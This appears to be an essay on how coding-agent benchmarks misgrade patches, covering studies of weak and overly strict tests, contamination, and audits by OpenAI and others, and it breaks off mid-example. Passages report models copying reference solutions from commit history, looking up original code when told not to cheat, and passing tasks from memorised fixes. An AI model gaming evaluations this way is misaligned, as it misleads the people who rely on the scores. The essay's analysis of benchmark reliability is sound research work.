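In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They first ran all of each project's existing test files instead of only the ones SWE-bench uses. After they excluded flaky tests and complaints about code style, 68 patches (7.8 percent) failed. These failures alone lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

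PatchDiff looks for differences between two patches that the existing tests don't reveal. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the changed code. For up to ten of those functions, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6 percent, and 215 of those 260 patches had passed all of the project's own tests.

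One of the 260 was CodeStory's patch for SymPy, an algebra library. When SymPy was set to leave expressions unevaluated, creating the point (1, 2) failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, because the function that extracts the imaginary part returned something Python treats as true, whatever the coordinate was. The reference patch checks explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check in this mode, so it allows the point (1, 2) but also the point (*i*, 1), which should still cause an error. PatchDiff's test tries to create that second point.

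Other differences are harder to judge. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure failed because its canvas could not be saved. After CodeStory's patch, a reloaded figure has no canvas, while the reference patch keeps it available. The issue doesn't specify which behaviour is right. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, mostly for similar reasons. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of such studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also insist on distinguishing a difference in behaviour from a judgment that the patch is wrong.

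If 22 in 77 is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 that PatchDiff didn't flag had failed the projects' own tests, for a total of about 97, or 11 percent of the 877. On this estimate, the agents' scores were 6.4 points too high on average (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). The uncertainty from the small sample alone means the share of wrong patches could be from about 8 to 14 percent. The estimate also treats every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share would be 31 percent.

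### A patch that mispairs data

Unlike PatchDiff, which shows its model the two patches being compared, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write new tests from only the issue, the old tests and the project's code. They ran the new tests on both patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and agreed on whether the old tests had been inadequate.

One of their cases comes from seaborn, another plotting library. Its PolyFit function fits a curve through points, each with an *x* and a *y* value, and the issue asked that it cope with missing values. The patch from an IBM agent began roughly like this:

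```python
y = data["y"].dropna()
x = data["x"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("different numbers of values")
```

Here `dropna` removes missing values. The patch removes them from each column separately, while the reference patch removes every row in which either value is missing. In the old test, every row with a missing value lacked both values, so the two methods gave the same result. The table shows what happens with four rows whose full values would be (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8).

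| Missing values | Points with the reference patch | Points with the IBM agent's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both values in row 2 (as in the old test) | (1, 2), (3, 6), (4, 8) | (1, 2), (3, 6), (4, 8) |
| Only *x* in row 2 | (1, 2), (3, 6), (4, 8) | None: the function stops with an error |
| *x* in row 2 and *y* in row 4 | (1, 2), (3, 6) | (1, 2), (3, 4), (4, 6) |

UTBoost's new test resembles the second row, where the patch causes an error. The third row is worse for a user. Both columns have three values left, so the function raises no error and fits a curve through two points that were never in the data. Unlike the Matplotlib patch, this one is clearly wrong, because it fails to do what was explicitly requested in the issue.

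Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and stronger tests rejected 92 of them.

They also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results. It identifies which tests passed by searching the printed log for patterns, and it misread results that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting this fault changed the recorded test lists of 271 tasks and by itself exposed 79 patches that should have failed. With both corrections, the total came to 169.

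UTBoost can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, which was then about 82 percent of the 500. The two reviewers reduced false alarms, but Yu and colleagues do not estimate how many remained.

### Coverage, slicing and mutation

GPT-4o had no way of knowing which parts of a patch its tests left unexamined. SWE-ABS, a later system, looks for those parts systematically. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe it, and Boxi Yu is the first author of both papers. A small function is enough to show the steps. Suppose a museum decides to charge half price from the age of 65, and the reference patch adds the two lines in the middle:

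```python
def ticket_price(age, price, name):
    label = name.strip()
    if age >= 65:
        price = price / 2
    print(label)
    return price
```

SWE-ABS first gives GPT-5 the issue, the reference patch and the old tests, and asks for more tests. It then asks the model to loosen any test that depends on incidental details of the reference patch. For example, in a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the model wrote a test that required the exact text of an error message. The revised test checks only for the essential words.

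SWE-ABS next uses program slicing to find the lines that supply values to the changed lines or use their results. In the example, the slice includes `return price`, because the patch can change the price, and leaves out the two lines that deal with the label. To keep the slice small, SWE-ABS searches only the function or class that the patch changes, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the program.

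SWE-ABS then measures coverage, the share of those lines that the tests execute. If the only test is for a visitor aged 30, the line that halves the price never runs. SWE-ABS reports that line to the model, which might complete the coverage by adding a test for a visitor aged 70.

But suppose an agent wrote `age > 65` instead of `age >= 65`. Both tests would still pass and every line would still run, even though a visitor who is exactly 65 would pay full price. Coverage measures only which lines ran, so a test that called the function for a 70-year-old and ignored the answer would raise it just as much. As Wu and colleagues note, a test catches a wrong output by comparing it with an expected result.

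The last step, mutation, addresses this gap. A model changes the reference patch into a mutant, a version that still passes the old tests but is meant to be subtly wrong, such as one with `age > 65`. Language models then vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch, with three judgments per mutant. If a wrong mutant passes the strengthened tests, a model writes a test that rejects it, in this example a test for a visitor aged 65. If a mutant is equivalent to the reference patch but fails, a model loosens the test responsible. In a sample of 100 mutants, the models' verdicts on equivalence matched human verdicts for 98.

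The issue in another Astropy task asked Astropy to accept the word "NO", which marks missing data in a certain file format, in any mix of upper and lower case. A real mutant from this task accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the old tests contained only the first two spellings.

Yu and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78 percent), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2 percent). The score of the leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent. On 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by slightly more on average, so a harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests.

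Most of the effect came from GPT-5's initial tests, before slicing, coverage or mutation. Those tests caught wrong patches in 190 tasks. The coverage step raised this only to 198, and mutation raised it to 251. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, in 10 tasks. Some of that difference may be because GPT-5 is a newer model and was given the reference patch when it wrote the tests.

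### How many rejections were right

Seeing the reference patch also makes it easier to write a test that only that patch can pass. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them required details of the reference patch. In one of these tasks, pytest, a program for running tests, crashed when it tried to display a certain kind of data. The reference patch shortens the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test enforced that limit even though it isn't in the issue.

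They corrected the tests for the 53 tasks before computing the figures above, but these tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. Without those tasks, the average agent loses 11.2 percentage points instead of 14.6. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. Nobody has measured the share of correct patches rejected, which could be higher or lower.

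Two of the SWE-ABS researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by cause. They attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, with smaller groups for wrong data types and mistakes at the limits of a range. They had no category for correct patches that were wrongly rejected, so their review doesn't show how often that happened.

Their leading example is debatable. An issue asked Django to pass the database password to a PostgreSQL program through an environment variable, which must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches do not. The old test used the password "secret", while the new one uses a number, which makes those 25 patches fail. Whether they are wrong depends on whether Django should accept a password entered as a number, and the issue doesn't specify that. Reviewers following the PatchDiff study's rules might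 well have marked these patches undecided.

*TestJack* (2026), which presents a competing system, makes the same criticism more generally. It argues that SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the reference patch rather than the task description, so its tests can penalise choices that the task leaves open.

Models often write tests that are too strict. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports a trial on 30 tasks with patches from two models. Before any revision, the generated tests rejected 68 percent of one model's correct patches and 81 percent of the other's. Loosening the tests lowered these rejection rates to 34 and 49 percent, but the share of wrong patches that passed rose by 16 and 17.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra decided which patches were correct, so the figures include its mistakes.

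*SWEPatchTest* (2026) reports similar results for a larger collection of 619 tasks, checking generated tests against many correct and incorrect patches for each task. According to Wu and colleagues, the best set-up produced tests that failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch in 59 percent of tasks. The tests also correctly accepted or rejected every other patch in the sample in only 9 percent of tasks. That standard is demanding because one error among many patches fails the task. The source benchmarks' own tests determine which patches count as correct.

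The true share of wrong patches could be higher or lower than 19.78 percent, because some of the rejected patches were probably correct and some of those that passed are probably wrong. The figure also isn't directly comparable to PatchDiff's 11 percent, which comes from three older agents and from reviewers who gave patches the benefit of the doubt.

### Scores and rankings

If the same share of every agent's passing patches were wrong, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would be right. If *s* is an agent's score and *w* is the share of its passing patches that are wrong, its corrected score is *s*(1 − *w*), so two agents can change places only if their values of *w* differ. When the scores are close, a small difference in *w* is enough. For example, TRAE led live-SWE-agent by 78.8 to 77.4. With 20 percent of live-SWE-agent's passing patches wrong, TRAE would lose its lead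 if more than about 21.4 percent of its own were wrong.

The actual difference under SWE-ABS was larger. The table shows five of the 30 agents. The share of passing patches that were rejected can be calculated from the two scores.

| Agent | Old score | New score | Passing patches rejected | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 21% | 1, 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 16% | 2, 1 |
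| TRAE, earlier version | 75.2 | 58.0 | 23% | 7, 18 |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0 | 64.2 | 14% | 8, 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 15% | 20, 11 |

All 30 agents changed rank, but their old scores were within 8.4 points of one another, and four were tied at 71.2. Their losses ranged from 10.6 to 18.4 points, a spread nearly as wide as that of the scores, so some reshuffling was inevitable. UTBoost's earlier corrections were much smaller but still changed 11 of 45 ranks. The leader at that time, an Amazon agent, lost seven patches and the runner-up, devlo, lost three, which left them tied at 53.6 percent.

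Rankings changed less in another comparison in the SWE-ABS paper, which covers 29 language models run with the same simple agent. Their scores on the old tests ranged from 8.0 to 74.4 percent. Under the new tests, the best score fell to 58.0 percent, but only 12 of the 29 models changed rank, and none moved more than three places. The old tests were therefore good enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not to measure how many bugs a model had fixed or determine which of two models with close scores was better.

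The new ranking isn't necessarily right. Overly strict tests penalize agents most when their patches least resemble the reference, and this can distort a ranking as much as accepting a wrong patch. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) proposes checking whether the doubtful patches matter to a comparison by calculating the difference between the two scores for every possible set of verdicts on those patches. The comparison is decided if the same score is always higher, and open otherwise.

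PatchDiff's figures leave open whether LearnByInteract, which scored 60.2 percent, is better than OpenHands, which scored 53.0. Suppose that any patch PatchDiff flagged may be wrong and that all the others are correct. If only LearnByInteract's flagged patches are wrong, it loses by 12.2 points, and if only OpenHands's are, it wins by 21.6. If all the flagged patches are wrong, LearnByInteract still leads, by 40.8 percent to 38.6.

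Nafis shows that this last case limits what further testing can achieve. Tests can prove patches wrong but not right, so each new result can only move the comparison towards the case in which every doubtful patch is wrong. More tests could therefore confirm LearnByInteract's lead but could not put OpenHands ahead. Somebody would have to show that some of OpenHands's doubtful patches are correct, for example by reading them, to do that.

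## Tests that reject correct solutions: OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

The tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject some patches that correctly resolve the issue. OpenAI had selected the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024, partly to exclude such tests. By early 2026, the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

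OpenAI ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and picked out the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
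|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| All | 59.4% | 82 |

### A function name that nobody mentioned

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type declarations. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. In the task pylint-4551, the agent gets this complaint and has to write the fix.

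The maintainers' own fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and their tests load it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Python executes this line before it runs any test in the file. If an agent has named its helper `read_type_hint`, or has put the same code into an existing function, Python stops with this message:

```
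ImportError: cannot import name 'get_annotation' from 'pylint.pyreverse.utils'
```

None of the tests in the file then runs, so SWE-bench rejects the patch even if it produces perfect diagrams. A test that ran pyreverse on a small class and checked the resulting diagram would have accepted any of these patches.

SWE-bench's builders had tried to exclude tasks whose tests call a function that only the reference patch introduces, but they missed this one, and OpenAI's reviewers later missed it too. The fault is easy to overlook when the reference patch is the only solution available, because the function has a sensible name and the tests use it correctly. It is much easier to notice once a model has written a working patch that fails the tests.

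### One issue described, three tested

The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, a function in the algebra library SymPy that looks for whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should have returned 0, because 0⁵ and 17*17 are both divisible by 17, but it didn't. An agent can fix this by adding a check for multiples of *p*.

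But the maintainers' pull request closed three issues, and SWE-bench took the description from one of them and the tests from all three. According to the pull request's release note, the function now also supports composite moduli, which are values of *p* that aren't prime. This is a much bigger job than adding a missing zero. If *p* is a prime such as 17, only two numbers below it, 1 and 16, have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. If *p* is 15, there are four such numbers (1, 4, 11 and 14). An agent that reads only about the missing zero has no reason to handle composite moduli.

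In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. SWE-bench gives the agent the issue as its specification but grades the patch against the whole pull request.

### How high a fair score can go

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports it as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 percent of the 500. If no correct patch could pass them except by luck, an agent that solved all the others would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 2.7 points lower, a difference of 13 or 14 tasks.

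An agent can score above 83.6 percent because it may choose the name that the tests require by chance or infer it from the project's conventions. o3 may have passed some of the 82 tasks in some of its 64 runs. The 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may also have flaws, but their tests accept at least some patches, since o3 passed those tasks consistently.

An agent that scores above 83.6 percent has passed at least one task whose tests can reject correct work, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether it did so by skill, luck or memory. Small gains just below that level are also hard to interpret. An agent that moves from 80 to 82 percent has passed ten more tasks, which may be sound tasks it had previously failed or flawed ones on which it guessed right.

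### Why an earlier estimate was lower

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. They also started from failed tasks, the 85 out of 500 that none of the five best agents on the leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, or 35 percent. At that rate, about 30 of the unsolved tasks would be flawed, or 6 percent of the benchmark. They reached 10 percent by also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved.

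Failed tasks are a sensible place to look for flaws, since a test that rejects correct patches makes most agents fail. But the flaw rate among them can't be applied to tasks that agents solve easily, and the total depends on how many tasks count as failures. If Brand and Denain's 35 percent held for OpenAI's 138 tasks, 48 of them would be flawed, or 9.7 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI's larger pool therefore accounts for the increase from 6 to about 10 percent. The remaining increase, from about 10 to 16.4 percent, is due to OpenAI's reviewers finding flaws in a larger share of the tasks they read.

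Chance may explain some of that. Finding 14 flawed tasks in a sample of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 22 to 50 percent. The number of readers probably matters too, because six engineers will notice problems that one or two would miss. A stricter standard is a less likely explanation, since Brand and Denain deliberately read the tasks strictly to get an upper limit. They counted one task as flawed because the issue mentioned negative hours and the tests also covered negative minutes, which many programmers would consider fair.

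An audit that starts from the tasks a model fails also becomes less effective as models memorize the answers. If a model passes a flawed task because it has memorized the fix, the auditors won't review that task.

### When a model remembers the fix

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because the projects are public. Brand and Denain point out that half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier. A model may already have been trained on a task's issue, merged fix, tests and release notes.

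Having seen the fix in training helps a model most on tasks with overly strict tests. When the tests are fair, a model that has never seen the fix can still pass by solving the problem. To pass pylint-4551, it must also choose the name `get_annotation`, which a model that has read Pylint's later code may know.

OpenAI noticed this in its own model GPT-5.2, which passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was added in 4.1). It then implemented the parameter, writing that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

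A few such tasks can reverse a ranking. Suppose that one model remembers enough to pass 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, and another has never seen any of the fixes but is better at solving the sound ones:

| | Sound tasks solved (of 418) | Flawed tasks passed (of 82) | Score on all 500 | Score on the sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with memory | 380 | 31 | 82.2% | 90.9% |
| Model without memory | 400 | 0 | 80.0% | 95.7% |

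To find out how common such memorization is, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns. One judging model rated how much each answer revealed about the task. GPT-5 had the reference patches, so another judge checked that its prompts had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then read the strongest cases that OpenAI published. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks.

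Gemini 3 Flash did this for the Django username task. Given only the task's ID, it produced the two changed patterns and the correct line numbers. Its version of the issue was slightly wrong. The user had suggested a pattern starting with `\A`, but Gemini's version contained the pattern from the merged fix, which starts with a caret, so the model had apparently memorized the fix better than the issue.

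In another case, GPT-5.2 remembered the code but not where it belonged. The issue asked Django's login code to stop searching the database when there is no username. After the merged fix, the function begins like this:

```python
def authenticate(self, request, username=None, password=None, **kwargs):
    if username is None:
        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
    if username is None or password is None:
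        return
```

The fix added the last two lines. GPT-5.2 recalled both word for word from a fragment of the issue, and OpenAI describes the result as the exact reference patch. But GPT-5.2 put them at the top of the function, before the code that looks for the username under another label. Some sites use an e-mail address as the username and may pass it to this function as `email`. If they do, GPT-5.2's version would check `username` while it was still empty and refuse the login.

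These cases prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much of a score comes from memory. OpenAI says that models are more likely to pass tasks they have seen, but doesn't say how much more likely, or on how many tasks it found strong recall. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older sets of short programming problems. The study found that models did 32 to 62.5 percent better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Part of that gap may exist because common kinds of problem are also easier.

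### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a substitute until better benchmarks were available. Scale Labs had designed it with both problems in mind. Its public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which set conditions on reusing the code, and Scale Labs expected this to keep the code out of companies' training data. For each task, experts also wrote a list of requirements and, in some cases, a description of the interface, which should specify names like `get_annotation`. The best models initially solved about 23 percent of the public tasks, and eight months later the best score was 80.3 percent.

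OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times by exploring the project, running its tests and studying the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from the instructions, the tests and the reference patch before they looked at the filter's analysis.

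| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 | Share with low-coverage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI sorts the flaws into four kinds. Some tests are too strict about how the code is written. Some instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably guess. Other instructions are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. These three kinds cause false rejects. The fourth, low coverage, causes false accepts because the tests check too little of the requested feature.

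The two reviews chose the same kinds of flaw in 74 percent of cases, and the engineers more often found several flaws in one task. OpenAI reports no review of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so neither count covers the whole benchmark, and some of those tasks may also be broken. OpenAI also doesn't mention including sound tasks to check whether the reviewers would clear them. The reviewers saw only tasks that had already been flagged, which may have made them more likely to find flaws.

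Models can still pass many of the broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks unbroken. It must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Up to 69 of those could be tasks whose tests have low coverage, which makes them easy to pass. At least 36 others had faults that should have made them harder to pass.

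Besides luck and memory, copying may explain some of these passes. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, found that some models had taken the correct solution from a project's commit history (the record of its past changes). The fault is in how the benchmark sets up the task. Better tests would not have prevented the copying, because a copied reference patch passes them all.

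OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and did not name a replacement. It traces the flaws to the use of merged pull requests. Maintainers and contributors often settle the details of a change in a long discussion, and the tests check the version they agreed on. A benchmark that uses only the opening description and the final tests leaves out much of what was decided in between. Scale Labs' lists of requirements were meant to fill that gap, but the audit suggests that even experts who can see the finished patch often leave something out.

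### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks. In February The Decoder pointed to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. OpenAI also had reason to dislike Pro because its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on it in Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, compared with between 64 and 84 on the other tests. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, in mid-June, which raised Codex's overall score from 65 to 76. That put Codex ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, and just behind Claude Code with Fable 5, at 77.

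Having a motive doesn't make OpenAI's findings wrong. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, so the February audit was also an admission that its own review had failed. Anyone can check the Pylint example by opening the test file and finding the line that imports `get_annotation`. The totals are harder to check because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Other researchers can't confirm the figure of 82 or calculate what each model would score without those tasks.

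Such a recalculation would also be biased toward models that fail the same tasks as o3, because all 82 tasks came from o3's failures. Suppose two models each solve 350 of the 500 tasks, or 70 percent. If the first passed none of the 82, removing them raises its score to 83.7 percent. If the second passed 20 of them, perhaps by correctly inferring what the maintainers wanted, its score rises only to 78.9 percent. An audit that also sampled tasks at random, including ones that o3 solved, would reduce this bias.

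### Tasks written for the benchmark

One remedy is to write new tasks instead of taking them from merged pull requests. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, first published in May 2026, has 113 tasks in five programming languages. Epoch AI describes them as original tasks set in 91 active open-source projects. The task writers never submitted their solutions to those projects, so a model can't have learned the solutions from the projects' later code. Each task has handwritten tests that check observable behaviour, and the agents work without internet access.

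Datacurve claims that its tests are also far more accurate than Pro's. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the comparison. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for a total of 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

| Benchmark | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
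|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve benefits if people use DeepSWE instead of Pro, and its judge can make mistakes. If the judge approves a faulty patch that the tests rightly rejected, the comparison counts a false reject. The 900 attempts come from only 30 tasks, and a test like the one in pylint-4551 rejects nearly every attempt at its task, so the results are far from independent. If they are treated as 30 observations, they are compatible with a false-reject rate for Pro of about 12 to 42 percent.

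If Pro's tests reject 24 percent of correct patches, as Datacurve estimates, an agent that wrote only correct patches would score about 76 percent, but a real model has scored 80.3 percent. Either the estimate is too high or that model passed some tasks from memory or by copying. OpenAI got a similar figure by a different method. Not counting tasks with low coverage, its engineers judged about 180 of the 731 tasks broken, or 25 percent. OpenAI's figure is a share of tasks and Datacurve's is a share of correct patches, so the match is partly a coincidence, but both indicate that false rejects on Pro are common.

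Someone other than DeepSWE's maker needs to confirm its low error rates. Some outside checking is easy because each task comes with a reference solution and tests. Within a week of the benchmark's release, Kim (2026) set out in *Auditing DeepSWE* to check whether each reference solution passes its own tests. This kind of check can expose a broken reference solution but not tests that are too strict, since Pylint's reference patch passes its tests even though they are too strict. Publishing the solutions also means that later models may be trained on them.

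### Testing only what a program does

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests only how a program behaves, so a solution can't fail because a helper function's name doesn't match one hidden in the tests. Each of its 200 tasks is based on a finished program, such as the database SQLite or the video tool FFmpeg. The agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. The tests run the new program and check what it prints, its exit code and the files it creates.

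Tests of outside behaviour can still be too strict. A test might require a number with exactly 12 decimal places when the documentation doesn't specify the precision. But the agent can run the original program with the same input and see its output. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks for tests that use options missing from the documentation and found none. In five tasks, details such as rounding could have affected the output, but no test depended on them.

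Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent weak tests. A language-model agent wrote the tests, and an automatic check flagged those that examined only the exit code or a few characters of the output. A dummy program that did nothing useful passed 3.7 percent of the tests written with this check and 18.5 percent of those written without it. They then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed. In a sample of 100 projects, the agent's tests ran about 80 percent of the code on average, compared with 57 percent for the projects' own tests. But on 12 projects that had their own tests of outside behaviour, the projects' tests ran slightly more of the code than the agent's, 66 percent compared with 62 percent.

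None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried in May 2026 passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs. Passing every test is demanding because the median task has 770 of them. If a rebuilt program had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of differing from the original on each test, it would fail the median task 54 percent of the time. The specification includes the original's accidental behaviour, so some of those differences might not matter to any user. Bun's old tests similarly required an error for deeply nested tables.

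ProgramBench's programs are public too, so a model may remember their code. Yang and colleagues tried to make memory less useful by requiring a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models did somewhat better, and the others hardly changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models relied on memory. Internet access had a clearer effect. When four models had it and were told not to cheat, judging models flagged cheating in 20 to 36 percent of the tasks for the three stronger ones, mostly because the agent had looked up the original code. Because the judges often disagreed, the standard version of the benchmark blocks the internet.

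Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents a 50-task version of ProgramBench made by a different process. Vetto says its audit of the original found duplicated tests, faulty environments, unfair tests and ways for agents to cheat. Duplicates matter because the share of tests passed then counts the same behaviour several times. Vetto has an interest in finding faults in the benchmark it reworked, but Yang and colleagues were also checking their own benchmark when they audited its fairness.

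The method needs a finished program to copy, so it doesn't suit most of the work in SWE-bench. A benchmark writer can still follow the same principle by testing what the user will see, as the check of pyreverse's diagrams does, but must then state every detail of the output that the tests require.

### Private tasks and public audits

OpenAI also recommends keeping tasks private. In its benchmark GDPval, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions. Private tasks reduce contamination, and a reviewer can accept a good solution that nobody foresaw. OpenAI admits that this approach takes a lot of resources. Human review also replaces the automatic grading that made code attractive for benchmarks.

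Private tasks are also hard for outsiders to check. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1 percent on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them, and gave no results for other companies' models. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have also published scores on internal benchmarks. If a quarter of the tests in one of these benchmarks rejected correct solutions, nobody outside the company could find out.

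Ganhotra proposes a rule for both public and private benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Anyone who publishes a score would also publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how they checked for leaked solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, they should have a separate score. In the two-model example above, that score would put the model without memory ahead.

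Companies already disclose some of this. Ganhotra quotes notes from the announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in which the companies acknowledge signs of memorization in the benchmarks they cite. Such notes warn readers, but readers would need a verdict on each task to correct the score. If a benchmark is private and only the verdicts are published, readers could check little, so an outside auditor would need access to the tasks.

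A list of unstated requirements would be useful even without a new score. The entry for pylint-4551 would be that the tests need a function called `get_annotation` in a particular file. The benchmark's maintainers could then add that requirement to the instructions or rewrite the test. Finding such requirements is the laborious part. OpenAI's two audits took at least 2,258 reviews, with six engineers on each of 138 tasks and five on each of 286. The agents that helped with the second audit flagged fewer tasks than the engineers did, but they could make a first pass affordable for benchmarks with less funding.

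## Patch inspection: maintainers review patches that passed

In most open-source projects, a maintainer reads a pull request before merging it and may reject it even if it passes every test. SWE-bench leaves out this review. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and they rejected more than half of the patches that had passed the tests.

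### What a reader can see in a patch

A patch is easier to inspect than most work because it contains only what changed. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. A patch shows the old lines next to the new ones, which lets a reader compare the behaviour before and after. Version-control software such as Git also keeps every earlier change with its author, date and explanation, so a reader can look up why an odd line was added.

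If a merged patch causes trouble, one command creates a patch that reverses it. But reversing a patch does not restore data that the faulty code deleted, and it becomes harder once later changes depend on the patch.

In this invented example, a shop's import program crashes on the price "$1,200", and the issue asks for support for currency signs. The only new test expects `parse_price("$1,200")` to return 1200. An agent submits this patch, shown with notes on the right:

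```diff
 def parse_price(text):
-    return float(text)
+    text = text.strip().replace(",", "")    repeats clean_number()
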